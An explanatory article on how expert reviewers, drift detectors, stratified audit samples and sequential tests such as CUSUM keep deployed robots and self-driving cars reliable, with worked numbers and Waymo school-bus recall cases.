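# Expert human review of deployed robots, simulations and self-driving vehicles: detecting drift, verifying outputs and correcting models

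## What experts do once a machine is in service

In expert human review, companies and laboratories pay people to keep robots, self-driving vehicles and simulators reliable after release. These people watch the machines, judge what they did, step in when something goes wrong and supply better actions for later training. Many of these machines run on a learned policy, a model that turns what the machine senses into what it does. Engineers train a policy on examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so they cannot read the rules to find out where it will fail. Many failures also raise no fault code. For example, a delivery robot that leaves a parcel at the wrong door still reports a completed delivery.

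A hypothetical fleet of 200 delivery robots makes 10,000 runs a week. A run is one complete attempt at a task, in this case a trip from depot to door. In 200 of those runs (2%), something goes wrong that the software does not detect. The company's experts have time to review 400 runs a week. If they chose them at random, they would see about 8 of the 200 failures.

### Why a policy that passed its tests can fail later

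Tests are much shorter than service, so they can miss failures that later occur regularly. Suppose the company tried its policy on 1,000 runs before release and saw no failures. A policy that fails 0.3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing such a test without a failure, but at 10,000 runs a week it would fail about 30 times a week.

The test runs also have to resemble the work. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, lists what still disrupts the most capable robot-arm policies: the shape and position of objects, the lighting, the wording of an instruction, and irrelevant features of the surroundings. Agia argues that everyday places vary so much that any deployed policy will eventually encounter a situation it handles badly, however large its training set.

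A robot's actions change what it senses next, so one mistake can lead to others, which engineers call compounding error. When a model that labels photographs gets one wrong, the mistake does not affect the next photograph. Suppose a shirt-folding robot grips a sleeve two centimetres off. The cloth bunches into a shape that hardly occurs in the training examples, because the people who supplied them were good at folding shirts and seldom had to rescue a bad fold. The policy's next action is then little better than a guess, and it may leave the shirt in an even less familiar shape.

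A small calculation gives its possible size. Say a policy chooses wrongly once in 1,000 decisions while the situation is familiar, and a run takes 100 decisions. If the machine recovered from each mistake at once, the expected number of wrong decisions per run would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. In the worst case the first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. With error rate $\varepsilon$ and run length $T$, the expected number is then

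$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1),$$

which comes to about 4.9 for these figures, nearly fifty times as many. For small $\varepsilon$ the sum is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$, so a run twice as long contains about four times as many wrong decisions. Real machines fall somewhere between the two cases, since they do recover from many slips. But even with instant recovery, 9.5% of runs contain at least one mistake, while a test that scored single decisions on recorded data would give the policy 99.9%.

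### How the world can move away from the training data

Drift is a change in the world or the system after release that alters how often the model is right. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes any such change as a shift in the joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the inputs and Y is the right answers.

The distribution of inputs, P(X), can change while the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, low winter sun can wash out a traffic light in a car's camera image, but red still means stop. When a warehouse replaces its lamps, every box can look yellower to the robot, though the correct grip is the same. Li and colleagues list seasons and sensor corruption among the usual causes.

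The mix of cases can change, which shifts P(Y) even though each kind of case looks the same as before. A self-driving taxi that encountered almost no stopped school buses in July encounters them every morning once the school term starts. In the example fleet, suppose 90% of deliveries go to street doors and fail 1% of the time, while 10% go to apartment blocks and fail 11% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. If apartment blocks grow to 20% of deliveries, the rate rises to 3%, even though the robots are no worse at either kind of delivery.

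The right answer can also change while the input stays the same, which is a change in P(Y|X). For example, a state bans right turns on red but the junctions look the same, or a building manager bans robots from leaving parcels in the lobby but nobody puts up a sign. A label-free alarm is an automatic warning computed from the machine's inputs or outputs without human verdicts, so it cannot detect these changes when the images stay the same. This makes people hard to replace here. The same alarm may well go off over the new warehouse lamps, which the robot might handle well. As Agia notes, a difference in what the sensors record does not always lead to a failure.

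Simulators go out of date in the same ways. A car can keep passing its simulated tests at a junction after the city has rebuilt the real one.

### Drift in the world, a bad update, an old weakness

A rise in failures can look much the same on a chart whether the world or the machine has changed, but the remedies differ. If the world has changed, the policy needs examples from the new conditions. If the machine's body has changed, because gripper pads have worn smooth or a knock has shifted a camera, it needs a repair. Retraining the policy to compensate could restore the success rate for a while but hide a part that is still wearing out. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a section on learning from operation without concealing hardware drift.

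A software update can introduce a fault. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported an example to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. The new predictions caused the old feature, for the first time, to treat a Waymo car waiting behind or opposite a stopped school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

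Other weaknesses are present from the first day but appear only after enough driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers Waymo software, dating back to March 2022, that sometimes drove cars into chains and gates across the road. The regulator had listed seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more from 2024. Nobody was hurt. Even a long test programme could miss a fault that causes sixteen collisions in two years. A later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), also covers software dating back to March 2022, but the event that prompted it happened on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove in. Neither case is strictly drift, because the failures could appear without the software getting worse.

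Engineers can often find the cause of a failure by running old and new software on recordings of the same situations. If only the new version fails, the update caused the problem. If both versions fail on this month's recordings but pass on last year's, the operating conditions have changed. If both also fail on last year's recordings, the weakness is long-standing.

### The experts and what they produce

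In this field, an expert is a person trained to judge or control the machine. A safety driver sits in the vehicle with a hand near the wheel. A teleoperator steers a robot from a distance. A remote assistant answers questions that a driverless vehicle sends, and a log reviewer watches recordings afterwards. These experts give verdicts, corrections and advice, and one person may give all three in a single shift.

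A verdict is a judgement of whether an output or a run was acceptable. It takes little effort to give and carries little information, but some learning systems use no other feedback from people. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators looked after 96 robots during a training session of about seven hours, excluding lunch. They marked whether each attempt had succeeded, watched for danger and reset the scene for the next attempt. They gave no demonstrations or corrective actions.

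A correction is the action an expert supplies in place of the machine's own, often during a takeover, when the person controls the machine directly. It shows both that the machine's action was wrong and what it should have done. The evidence is weaker when the expert does nothing. MIT News, in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, describes a method from researchers at MIT and Microsoft in which a safety driver takes the wheel only when the car drives badly. Suppose the car's sensors cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car. The driver lets the car cruise past nine white cars but takes the wheel at the ambulance. The data then treat all ten encounters as the same situation, with nine labels of "acceptable" and one of "unacceptable", and a majority vote would mark it safe. The researchers used the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a statistical method for noisy labels, to identify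 such situations as blind spots in which the machine should ask a person. They tested the method on video games with a simulated human, which demonstrates the idea but does not show how well it works for cars on the road.

A person can advise a machine without taking control of it. The most common form of this for driverless cars is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice while its own software does the driving.

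### One failure, from discovery to re-check

The school-bus fault went through every stage of expert review, and people at Waymo, a Texas school district and two federal agencies left dated accounts of it.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first known case. In October, its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause.

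Meanwhile, the Austin Independent School District was checking the same cars with cameras on its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) describes how a recording becomes a citation. Software flags suspected violations, staff at the contractor BusPatrol filter the clips, and the district's police decide whether the driver broke the law. Waymo traced 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault.

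The correct action was clearly to stay stopped until the school bus's lights went off and its arm retracted. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a software change ahead of the normal schedule. After validating it, the company installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's filing does not describe any retraining. The closest step to retraining came in early December, when the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo described the session as data collection on light patterns and conditions. To retrain a learned policy, engineers add recordings of this kind to the training set, each paired with the instruction to remain stopped.

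A check after release showed that the fix had not stopped the violations. The district counted five after 5 November, the date on which Waymo had told it the updates were in place. Some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since installation took until 17 November. The violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January happened after installation was complete.

The immediate cause was different in the January case, where a remote assistant's wrong answer led the car to pass a school bus it had correctly stopped for. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent the assistant, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended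 stop arms.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the remedy complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a failure need not lead to a citation, as the first failure, on 22 September, did not.

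A company can also limit the damage while it looks for a fix. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving after seven of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes around San Francisco on 18 May 2026. It began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving once that spring, after six similar events in Phoenix, and had lifted the restriction when it judged its countermeasures sufficient.

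### False alarms and misses

Experts make two kinds of mistakes. A false alarm is a good run that the expert marks as a failure, and a miss is a failed run that the expert passes. A failed run that nobody reviewed does not count as a miss. Sensitivity is the share of real failures the expert catches, and specificity is the share of good runs the expert passes.

Suppose the delivery company's experts have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and review 400 random runs a week for ten weeks. Of those 4,000 runs, 80 (2%) are real failures.

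| | Expert marks a failure | Expert passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run really failed | 72 | 8 (misses) | 80 |
| Run was good | 196 (false alarms) | 3,724 | 3,920 |
| Total | 268 | 3,732 | 4,000 |

These reviewers are careful, yet only 72 of their 268 failure verdicts (27%) are right. Good runs outnumber failures 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on good runs produces more false alarms than correct failure verdicts. Taking the verdicts at face value would put the fleet's failure rate at 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A stricter reviewer would miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. Each false alarm can send an engineer looking for a fault that does not exist or add a wrong example to the training data.

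The same measures apply to automatic detectors, but repeated checks during a run make a false alarm more likely. Agia counts a detector as right about a failed run if it gives a warning at any point, and as right about a successful run only if it gives none. If a detector checks each run 100 times, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly flag 9.5% of successful runs. In the example fleet that is about 930 false alarms a week, more than twice the number of runs the experts have time to review.

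## Choosing which runs the experts review

The delivery company can review 400 of its 10,000 weekly runs. Engineers need examples of failures so they can fix the causes, and managers need to know how often the fleet fails. Reviewing a random sample gives a fair estimate of the failure rate but finds only about 8 failures. Reviewing runs that look risky finds more, but their failure rate is higher than the fleet's. An automatic alarm can pick out the risky runs because it can check all 10,000 without expert verdicts.

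### Alarms that compare inputs

The simplest label-free alarms compare a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch from a time when the policy worked well. Engineers first reduce each camera image to numbers, such as its average brightness or a list of features computed by a neural network. They then choose how to measure the difference between the two batches and how large a difference sets off the alarm.

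The population stability index (PSI), a measure common in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins. If a bin $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the reference images and $q_i$ of the recent ones, the index is

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose the company sets four brightness bins so that each holds 25% of last year's images. This week the shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from darkest to brightest. The four terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071, which add up to 0.23. This is above 0.2, a standard industry threshold, so the alarm goes off.

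The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not use bins. At every level of brightness, it compares the shares of reference and recent images that are darker than that level, and takes the largest gap. In the example, half of last year's images were darker than the middle boundary, against 30% of this week's, so the largest gap is at least 20 percentage points. With a very large reference batch and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test flags drift when the gap exceeds about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for a recent batch of $n$ images, or 19 points for 50 images and 10 points for 200.

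Both measures usually check one number at a time, so they can miss a new combination of familiar values. If a faulty camera darkens some daytime images while new street lamps brighten some night-time ones, the overall spreads of brightness and delivery times could each stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) points out that the KS distance does not extend beyond two dimensions, while a network's description of an image can contain hundreds of numbers.

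Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole lists of numbers. It uses a similarity function, often $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for two identical inputs and approaches 0 as they become more different. If $x$ and $x'$ are reference inputs and $y$ and $y'$ are recent ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)},$$

where each bar is an average over pairs. If nothing has changed, a recent input resembles a reference input about as much as two reference inputs resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, a computer shuffles the two batches together, splits them at random and recalculates, perhaps 100 times. The alarm goes off if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

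An alarm's reference batch can stay fixed or move forward in time, as *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes. A moving reference can hide slow drift, because last month's images have already drifted too. If the reference is a fixed batch from the summer, the alarm may go off every winter.

None of these measures shows whether the policy handles the new inputs well. *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices* (Ackerman, Dube and colleagues, 2021) describes software that searches labelled data for groups of inputs on which the model errs unusually often, then tests whether those groups make up a larger share of new data. For the delivery fleet, apartment blocks would be such a group, and a rise from 10% to 20% of deliveries would trigger an alert. In tests on three datasets, the groups contained 93 to 95% of the model's errors, but those errors were in the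 same data the software had searched to form the groups. A new kind of failure could also fall outside every group.

### Alarms that compare models

Another approach compares the answers of several models. Cerqueira and colleagues train a second model, the student, to imitate the deployed one. When the student starts to predict the deployed model's answers less accurately, the inputs have probably changed in a way that affects those answers.

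*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). D3M uses many slightly different versions of one model, because models that do equally well on familiar data tend to disagree more on data they handle badly. It has training, calibration and deployment steps.

Engineers train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each input. A computer can then sample from that range to generate many alternative sets of outputs without training more networks.

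To calibrate the alarm, the computer takes a batch of familiar inputs and generates the alternative sets of answers. It calculates the share of inputs on which each set differs from the main model's answers, then records the largest share. It repeats this with many familiar batches to estimate how large that share usually is.

After release, the computer does the same with each new batch. The alarm goes off if the new maximum would rank in, say, the top 10% of the calibration maximums. For example, if only one familiar batch in ten reached a maximum of 14%, a new batch of 50 inputs would set off the alarm when some alternative set differed from the main model on 7 or more of them.

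Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where they knew the model's accuracy fell. With batches of 50 inputs, it detected the drop 69% of the time for heart-disease records from other hospitals, 74% for a newly collected set of everyday photographs and 99% for tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten repeats at 50 inputs. An older method, Detectron, matched or beat D3M in most of these tests, but it needs the original training data and further training while the model is in service.

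D3M's main advantage is that it is designed to ignore harmless changes. In hospital records from 2018 onwards, the data changed over time but accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. A similar alarm might ignore the new warehouse lamps if the robot still handled the boxes well. But the tests covered medical records and images, and the models chose from a fixed list of answers. A robot-arm policy produces movements, so engineers would have to decide how different two movements must be to count as a disagreement.

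A batch alarm shows experts when to look, but they also need to know which runs to open. Disagreement can also be used for this, with a computer counting how many of the alternative answers differ on each run and ranking the recordings by that count. A company could also use these scores to call in a person during a run.

### False alarms over a month of monitoring

At D3M's 10% setting, daily batches would produce about three false alarms in a 30-day month even if nothing had changed. The actual number also depends on the detector and the batch size.

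Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with five detectors. The study used about 30,000 records from the Adult Income dataset, which has 14 features such as age and occupation, and did not involve robots or camera images. To count false alarms, Singh drew each day's batch from the reference data, so any alarm was false. To measure detection, Singh gradually raised the recorded ages by 5 to 20 years over ten days. Singh ran each setting five times.

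Besides PSI, KS and MMD, the study covered least-squares density difference (LSDD) and adversarial validation. LSDD estimates the difference between two distributions directly. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell recent records from reference ones, and if the classifier does clearly better than guessing, the batches differ. The detection figures in the table give the share of drift days on which the alarm went off, for batches of 200.

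| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 150 | Batch of 200 | Drift days detected, ages up 5 years | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

With batches of 50, PSI gave a false alarm every day. Singh used ten bins, so each held about five records, and chance makes such small counts uneven. If the reference batch is large and nothing has changed, ten equal bins give an average PSI of about $9/n$ for a batch of $n$ records. That is 0.18 for a batch of 50, just below the fixed threshold of 0.2, but 0.045 for a batch of 200. The KS threshold, by contrast, is higher for smaller batches.

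A large fleet can still have small batches. The example fleet makes about 1,430 runs a day, but if engineers monitor each of its 20 depots separately, each daily batch has only about 70 runs. They could combine runs from several days, but warnings would come later.

MMD raised few alarms in this study, but it detected none of the changes in age. Singh attributes the misses to MMD's default settings. A shift in one of 14 features only slightly changes the similarity between whole records. A company should therefore test an alarm before relying on it, using changes the company would want to detect, such as darkened images or a shifted camera.

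Some of Singh's low false-alarm counts deserve caution. A correctly calibrated test with a 5% false-alarm rate should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, even if it checks only one feature, yet KS gave between 0.2 and 0.4 in the table. Singh also reports that a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter when there are many features, greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it. The problem with PSI in small batches is much larger than these discrepancies.

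Real fleets may also produce more false alarms than the simulation, which drew records at random. Robot runs come in clusters, but the usual thresholds assume that runs are independent. A single rainy afternoon, for example, can fill a batch with hundreds of similar images.

### When the right answer changes

No detector in the table could detect the building manager's ban on leaving parcels in the lobby, because the ban changes the right answer but not the images. If the inputs and the policy stay the same, everything the alarm could calculate keeps the same distribution, so the alarm will go off as often as it did before the ban.

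Disagreement among models does not solve this, because all the versions learned the old rule and can give the same confident answer when it is now wrong. The mathematical analysis of D3M by Nguyen and colleagues therefore assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same after release.

People can detect the change only if they know about it. An expert with last month's instructions would still approve a parcel left in the lobby, even though that is now banned. The company has to send new traffic rules, customer requests and building policies to its reviewers as well as its engineers. It also has to give the reviewers some runs that do not trigger the alarm, since those are the runs the ban has turned into failures.

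### Asking for verdicts where the estimate is uncertain

Some monitors estimate a model's accuracy without expert verdicts and prompt experts for verdicts only when the estimate becomes too uncertain, which is called active labelling. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) presents a version designed for gradual change.

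Their method starts with inputs whose correct answers are known. At each later step, it pairs new inputs with similar ones from the previous step, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible. Tracing these pairs back to the original labelled inputs gives a probable answer for each new input. The method compares these answers with the model's outputs to estimate the model's current accuracy. A probable answer is uncertain if the input traces back to labelled examples with conflicting answers. Once the average uncertainty passes a threshold, the software requests labels for the most uncertain inputs.

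Koebler and colleagues compared labelling the most uncertain inputs with labelling randomly chosen ones, using three artificial datasets whose points moved gradually over 100 steps. Choosing the most uncertain inputs required 10 to 15 rounds of labelling, against 22 to 35 for random choice, with errors of similar size. On one dataset, the accuracy estimate was wrong by about 30 percentage points on average without new labels and by about 3 with them.

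Koebler and colleagues also tested a model that classified people in school yearbook portraits as male or female. They trained it on portraits from 1930 to 1934 and tracked its accuracy on later portraits, up to 2013. Accuracy fell sharply after 1966, which they suggest was because men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. Of the methods they compared, only theirs tracked this fall.

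The method suits a slow change of this kind better than a faulty software update, which can change a robot's behaviour overnight. It can also need many labels. In the artificial tests, each round covered half of the current batch, but the delivery company's experts can review only 4% of its runs. The method would probably also miss the lobby ban. New lobby deliveries look like old ones, which were all judged "acceptable", so the software's uncertainty about them would stay low.

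### Adding an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of runs drawn at random for review so that its failure rate estimates the whole fleet's. It can reveal failures that every alarm misses. A company can combine it with targeted review by using stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups and draws a random sample from each.

Suppose an alarm flags 500 of the week's 10,000 runs, including 120 of the 200 failures. The failure rate is 24% among the flagged runs and 0.84% among the other 9,500, which contain the remaining 80 failures. If the experts review 200 random runs from each group, they will find about 48 failures among the flagged runs and 1.7 among the others, or about 50 in total. A random sample of 400 from all the runs would contain about 8.

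Fifty failures in 400 reviews looks like a failure rate of 12%, six times the true rate. The figure is misleading because flagged runs make up half of the sample but only 5% of the fleet. To correct it, an analyst multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of all runs:

$$0.05 \times 24\% + 0.95 \times 0.84\% = 2.0\%.$$

Such an estimate still varies from week to week by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of that variation, is

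$$\sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g}},$$

where $w_g$ is a group's share of the fleet, $p_g$ its failure rate and $n_g$ the number of reviews in it. For this example, it comes to 0.63 percentage points, against 0.70 for a random sample of 400. The experts find six times as many failures, but the estimate of the fleet's failure rate is hardly any sharper. A purely random sample would need about 490 reviews to match it.

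Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged runs. Each failure found among them represents many others and raises the estimate by almost half a percentage point. Other ways of dividing the 400 reviews give different results, assuming that every verdict is correct:

| Reviews | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the fleet's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 8 | 0.70 points |
| 20 flagged, 380 unflagged | 8 | 0.65 points |
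| 79 flagged, 321 unflagged | 22 | 0.54 points |
| 200 flagged, 200 unflagged | 50 | 0.63 points |
| 300 flagged, 100 unflagged | 73 | 0.88 points |
| 400 flagged | 96 | no estimate possible |

The split of 20 and 380 follows each group's share of the fleet, which statisticians call proportional allocation. The split of 79 and 321, called Neyman allocation, gives the most precise estimate because it assigns more reviews to groups that are large or have variable results. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, use proportional allocation because analysts need many labels to learn how variable each group is. A company that reviews runs every week can estimate that variability from earlier weeks, although drift may have made those figures out of date.

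Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also give riskier cases within each group a higher chance of selection. They then correct for this, so that a case with four times the usual chance counts for a quarter as much. In one test, a model misread 1% of handwritten digits. With 100 labels, their method had about a ninth of the mean squared error of random sampling, which would have needed about nine times as many labels to match it. On credit-default data, their method was only 1.4 times as efficient as random sampling. On breast-cancer data, selection by risk score without groups did slightly worse than random sampling.

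Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, report gains of up to ten times on image datasets when they group cases by accurate predictions of the model's performance. Targeting can therefore make the estimated failure rate more precise if the predictions are good enough. In the delivery example, if the 500 flagged runs included 190 of the 200 failures instead of 120, the standard error with 200 reviews in each group would fall from 0.63 to 0.28 percentage points. The company would need verdicts on unflagged runs to know that its alarm caught this large a share of the failures.

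The lobby ban shows the danger of reviewing only flagged runs. If the ban turns 300 good deliveries a week into failures and the alarm flags none of them, the fleet's failure rate rises from 2% to 5%. Experts who review 400 flagged runs still find about 96 failures, as they did before the ban. With the even split, experts who know the new rule find about 8 failures among the 200 unflagged runs instead of 1.7, and the weighted estimate rises to 5%.

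The weights work only if the runs reviewed in each group are chosen at random. If an engineer picks the 200 flagged recordings that look most interesting, their failure rate no longer represents the other 300. The company can still pick out unusual recordings for review, but it should leave them out of the estimate.

Even a correctly calculated weekly estimate can be far off by chance. If the experts review 200 unflagged runs each week, they find no failures among them in about 18% of weeks. The estimate then drops to about 1.2%, and the formula gives a standard error of only 0.15 percentage points because it treats all unflagged runs as free of failures. Combining ten weeks of reviews makes it very unlikely that the experts find no failures among the unflagged runs, and reduces the standard error to 0.20 points, but a rise in failures during the tenth week would hardly change the average.

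## Detecting drift from the experts' verdicts

An audit sample measures the failure rate directly, so a rise in that rate is better evidence of harm than a change in the inputs. But the sample is small, so the company has to decide how many failures justify an alarm. The examples below use 400 randomly chosen runs a week and assume, except where stated, that every verdict is correct. A company that reviews risky runs at a higher rate would have to weight the verdicts or test each group separately.

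### Counting failures each week

At the fleet's usual failure rate of 2%, 400 runs contain 8 failures on average. If the rate doubles to 4%, they contain 16 on average. The actual counts vary by chance, so the company needs a cut-off between the two. An alarm set at 14 or more failures goes off falsely in about 3% of ordinary weeks. After the rate doubles, it goes off in about 73% of weeks, so the average delay in detecting the change is 1.4 weeks.

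The company repeats the test every week, so a 3% chance of a false alarm on each test becomes about an 82% chance of at least one over a year. Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely when each test includes all the earlier data. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, simulated a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and repeated it as a sample grew from 20 to 100 observations. At least one of the 81 tests gave a false alarm about 23% of the time. If each test had used a separate sample, the chance would have been 98%.

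Raising the cut-off to 20 failures reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1% a year. But the alarm catches the doubling in only 18% of weeks, so the average delay grows to 5.5 weeks. Detection is slow because the alarm uses only one week's count at a time. Three weeks with 13 failures each would not set off the alarm even at the original cut-off, though the chance of 39 or more failures in 1,200 runs is only about 0.3% at the usual rate.

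### Adding up evidence after every review

A sequential test accumulates evidence across verdicts and can stop after any of them. The classic version, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares two specific hypotheses, here that the failure rate is still 2% and that it has risen to 4%. After each verdict, a computer updates the ratio of the probability of all the verdicts so far at a 4% failure rate to their probability at 2%.

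A failure is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%, so it doubles the ratio. A success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running sum $S_t$, to which each verdict adds

$$x_t = \begin{cases}\ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 & \text{for a failure}\\ \ln(0.96/0.98) = -0.0206 & \text{for a success.}\end{cases}$$

One failure therefore cancels about 34 successes. The sum tends to rise if more than about 2.9% of runs fail and to fall otherwise.

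Suppose the alarm goes off when the verdicts are 100 times as probable at 4% as at 2%, which means a sum of $\ln 100 = 4.6$. A week with 14 failures adds only 1.7, so it does not set off the alarm on its own, but three such weeks in a row do. Once the failure rate has doubled, each review adds on average

$$0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 = 0.0079.$$

The expected delay is 4.6/0.0079, or about 580 reviews, if monitoring starts when the change happens. The true average is slightly longer because the last failure usually takes the sum past the threshold.

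This is about as fast as the weekly alarm at 14 failures, but the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the test runs. To see why, suppose the failure rate is still 2%. The next verdict doubles the ratio with probability 0.02 and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 with probability 0.98. Its expected multiplier is

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 1,$$

so the ratio has no tendency to grow. Mathematicians call a quantity of this kind a martingale. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/100 chance of ever reaching 100. The company can look after every review, because the guarantee covers all the looks together.

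In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) use a wider family of such quantities, called e-processes. An e-process is non-negative and never exceeds a martingale of this kind, so Ville's inequality limits its false alarms too. They also show that when the second explanation is true, the logarithm of the probability ratio grows faster on average than that of any other e-process. When they do not know the two probabilities, they estimate the ratio from labelled examples and set the threshold on a separate set. They tested this on language-model agents, aiming to stop failing tasks early.

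The delivery company's test works best for the change it was designed to find. The test would need about 130 reviews to detect a rise in the failure rate to 8%, but about 5,800 to detect a rise to 3%. Reviewer errors also slow it down. With the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity in the earlier example, a doubling of the true failure rate from 2% to 4% raises the share of failure verdicts only from 6.7% to 8.4%. Even a test designed for those two shares would need about 2,100 reviews, which would take more than five weeks.

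### When the change can come at any time

A sequential test that starts long before the change can be slow to detect it, because its sum falls by about 2.5 in each ordinary week. After ten such weeks the sum is near −25. If the failure rate then doubles, the sum needs about 3,800 reviews to climb back.

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the sum to zero whenever it would go below zero:

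$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t).$$

A long good record then no longer delays the alarm. The table compares CUSUM with weekly counts, and the CUSUM figures are approximate. The delays assume that the change comes at the start of a week and that the CUSUM sum is zero at that point.

| Alarm | Average time to a false alarm at 2% | Average delay after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or more failures in a week | 7 months | 1.4 weeks |
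| CUSUM, threshold 4.6 | 11 months | 1.2 weeks |
| 17 or more failures in a week | 5.7 years | 2.3 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 6.4 | 5.7 years | 1.8 weeks |
| 20 or more failures in a week | 91 years | 5.5 weeks |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.16 | 91 years | 2.6 weeks |

CUSUM's advantage is small when the company tolerates frequent false alarms and large when it does not. However, the reset weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Wald's test with a threshold of 100 has a 99% chance of never giving one, while CUSUM will eventually give one, and the company can only choose how long that takes on average.

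Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, explain where the guarantee comes from. Running CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new sequential test at every review and sounding the alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. If each test has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, then by Lorden's theorem the average time to the first false alarm is at least 100 reviews. An average of 100 would mean four false alarms a week. In this example the real average is about 19,000 reviews, so a company should calculate or simulate the average for its own alarm instead of relying on the theorem.

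### When the usual failure rate is uncertain

The company's usual failure rate of 2% is itself an estimate from a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method doesn't assume a known rate. It calculates an upper limit on the old error rate and a lower limit on the error rate since release, and gives a warning when the second exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit remains valid however often an analyst recalculates it. It can also allow the error rate to change during monitoring, provided that the runs are independent, which runs from the same rainy afternoon may not be.

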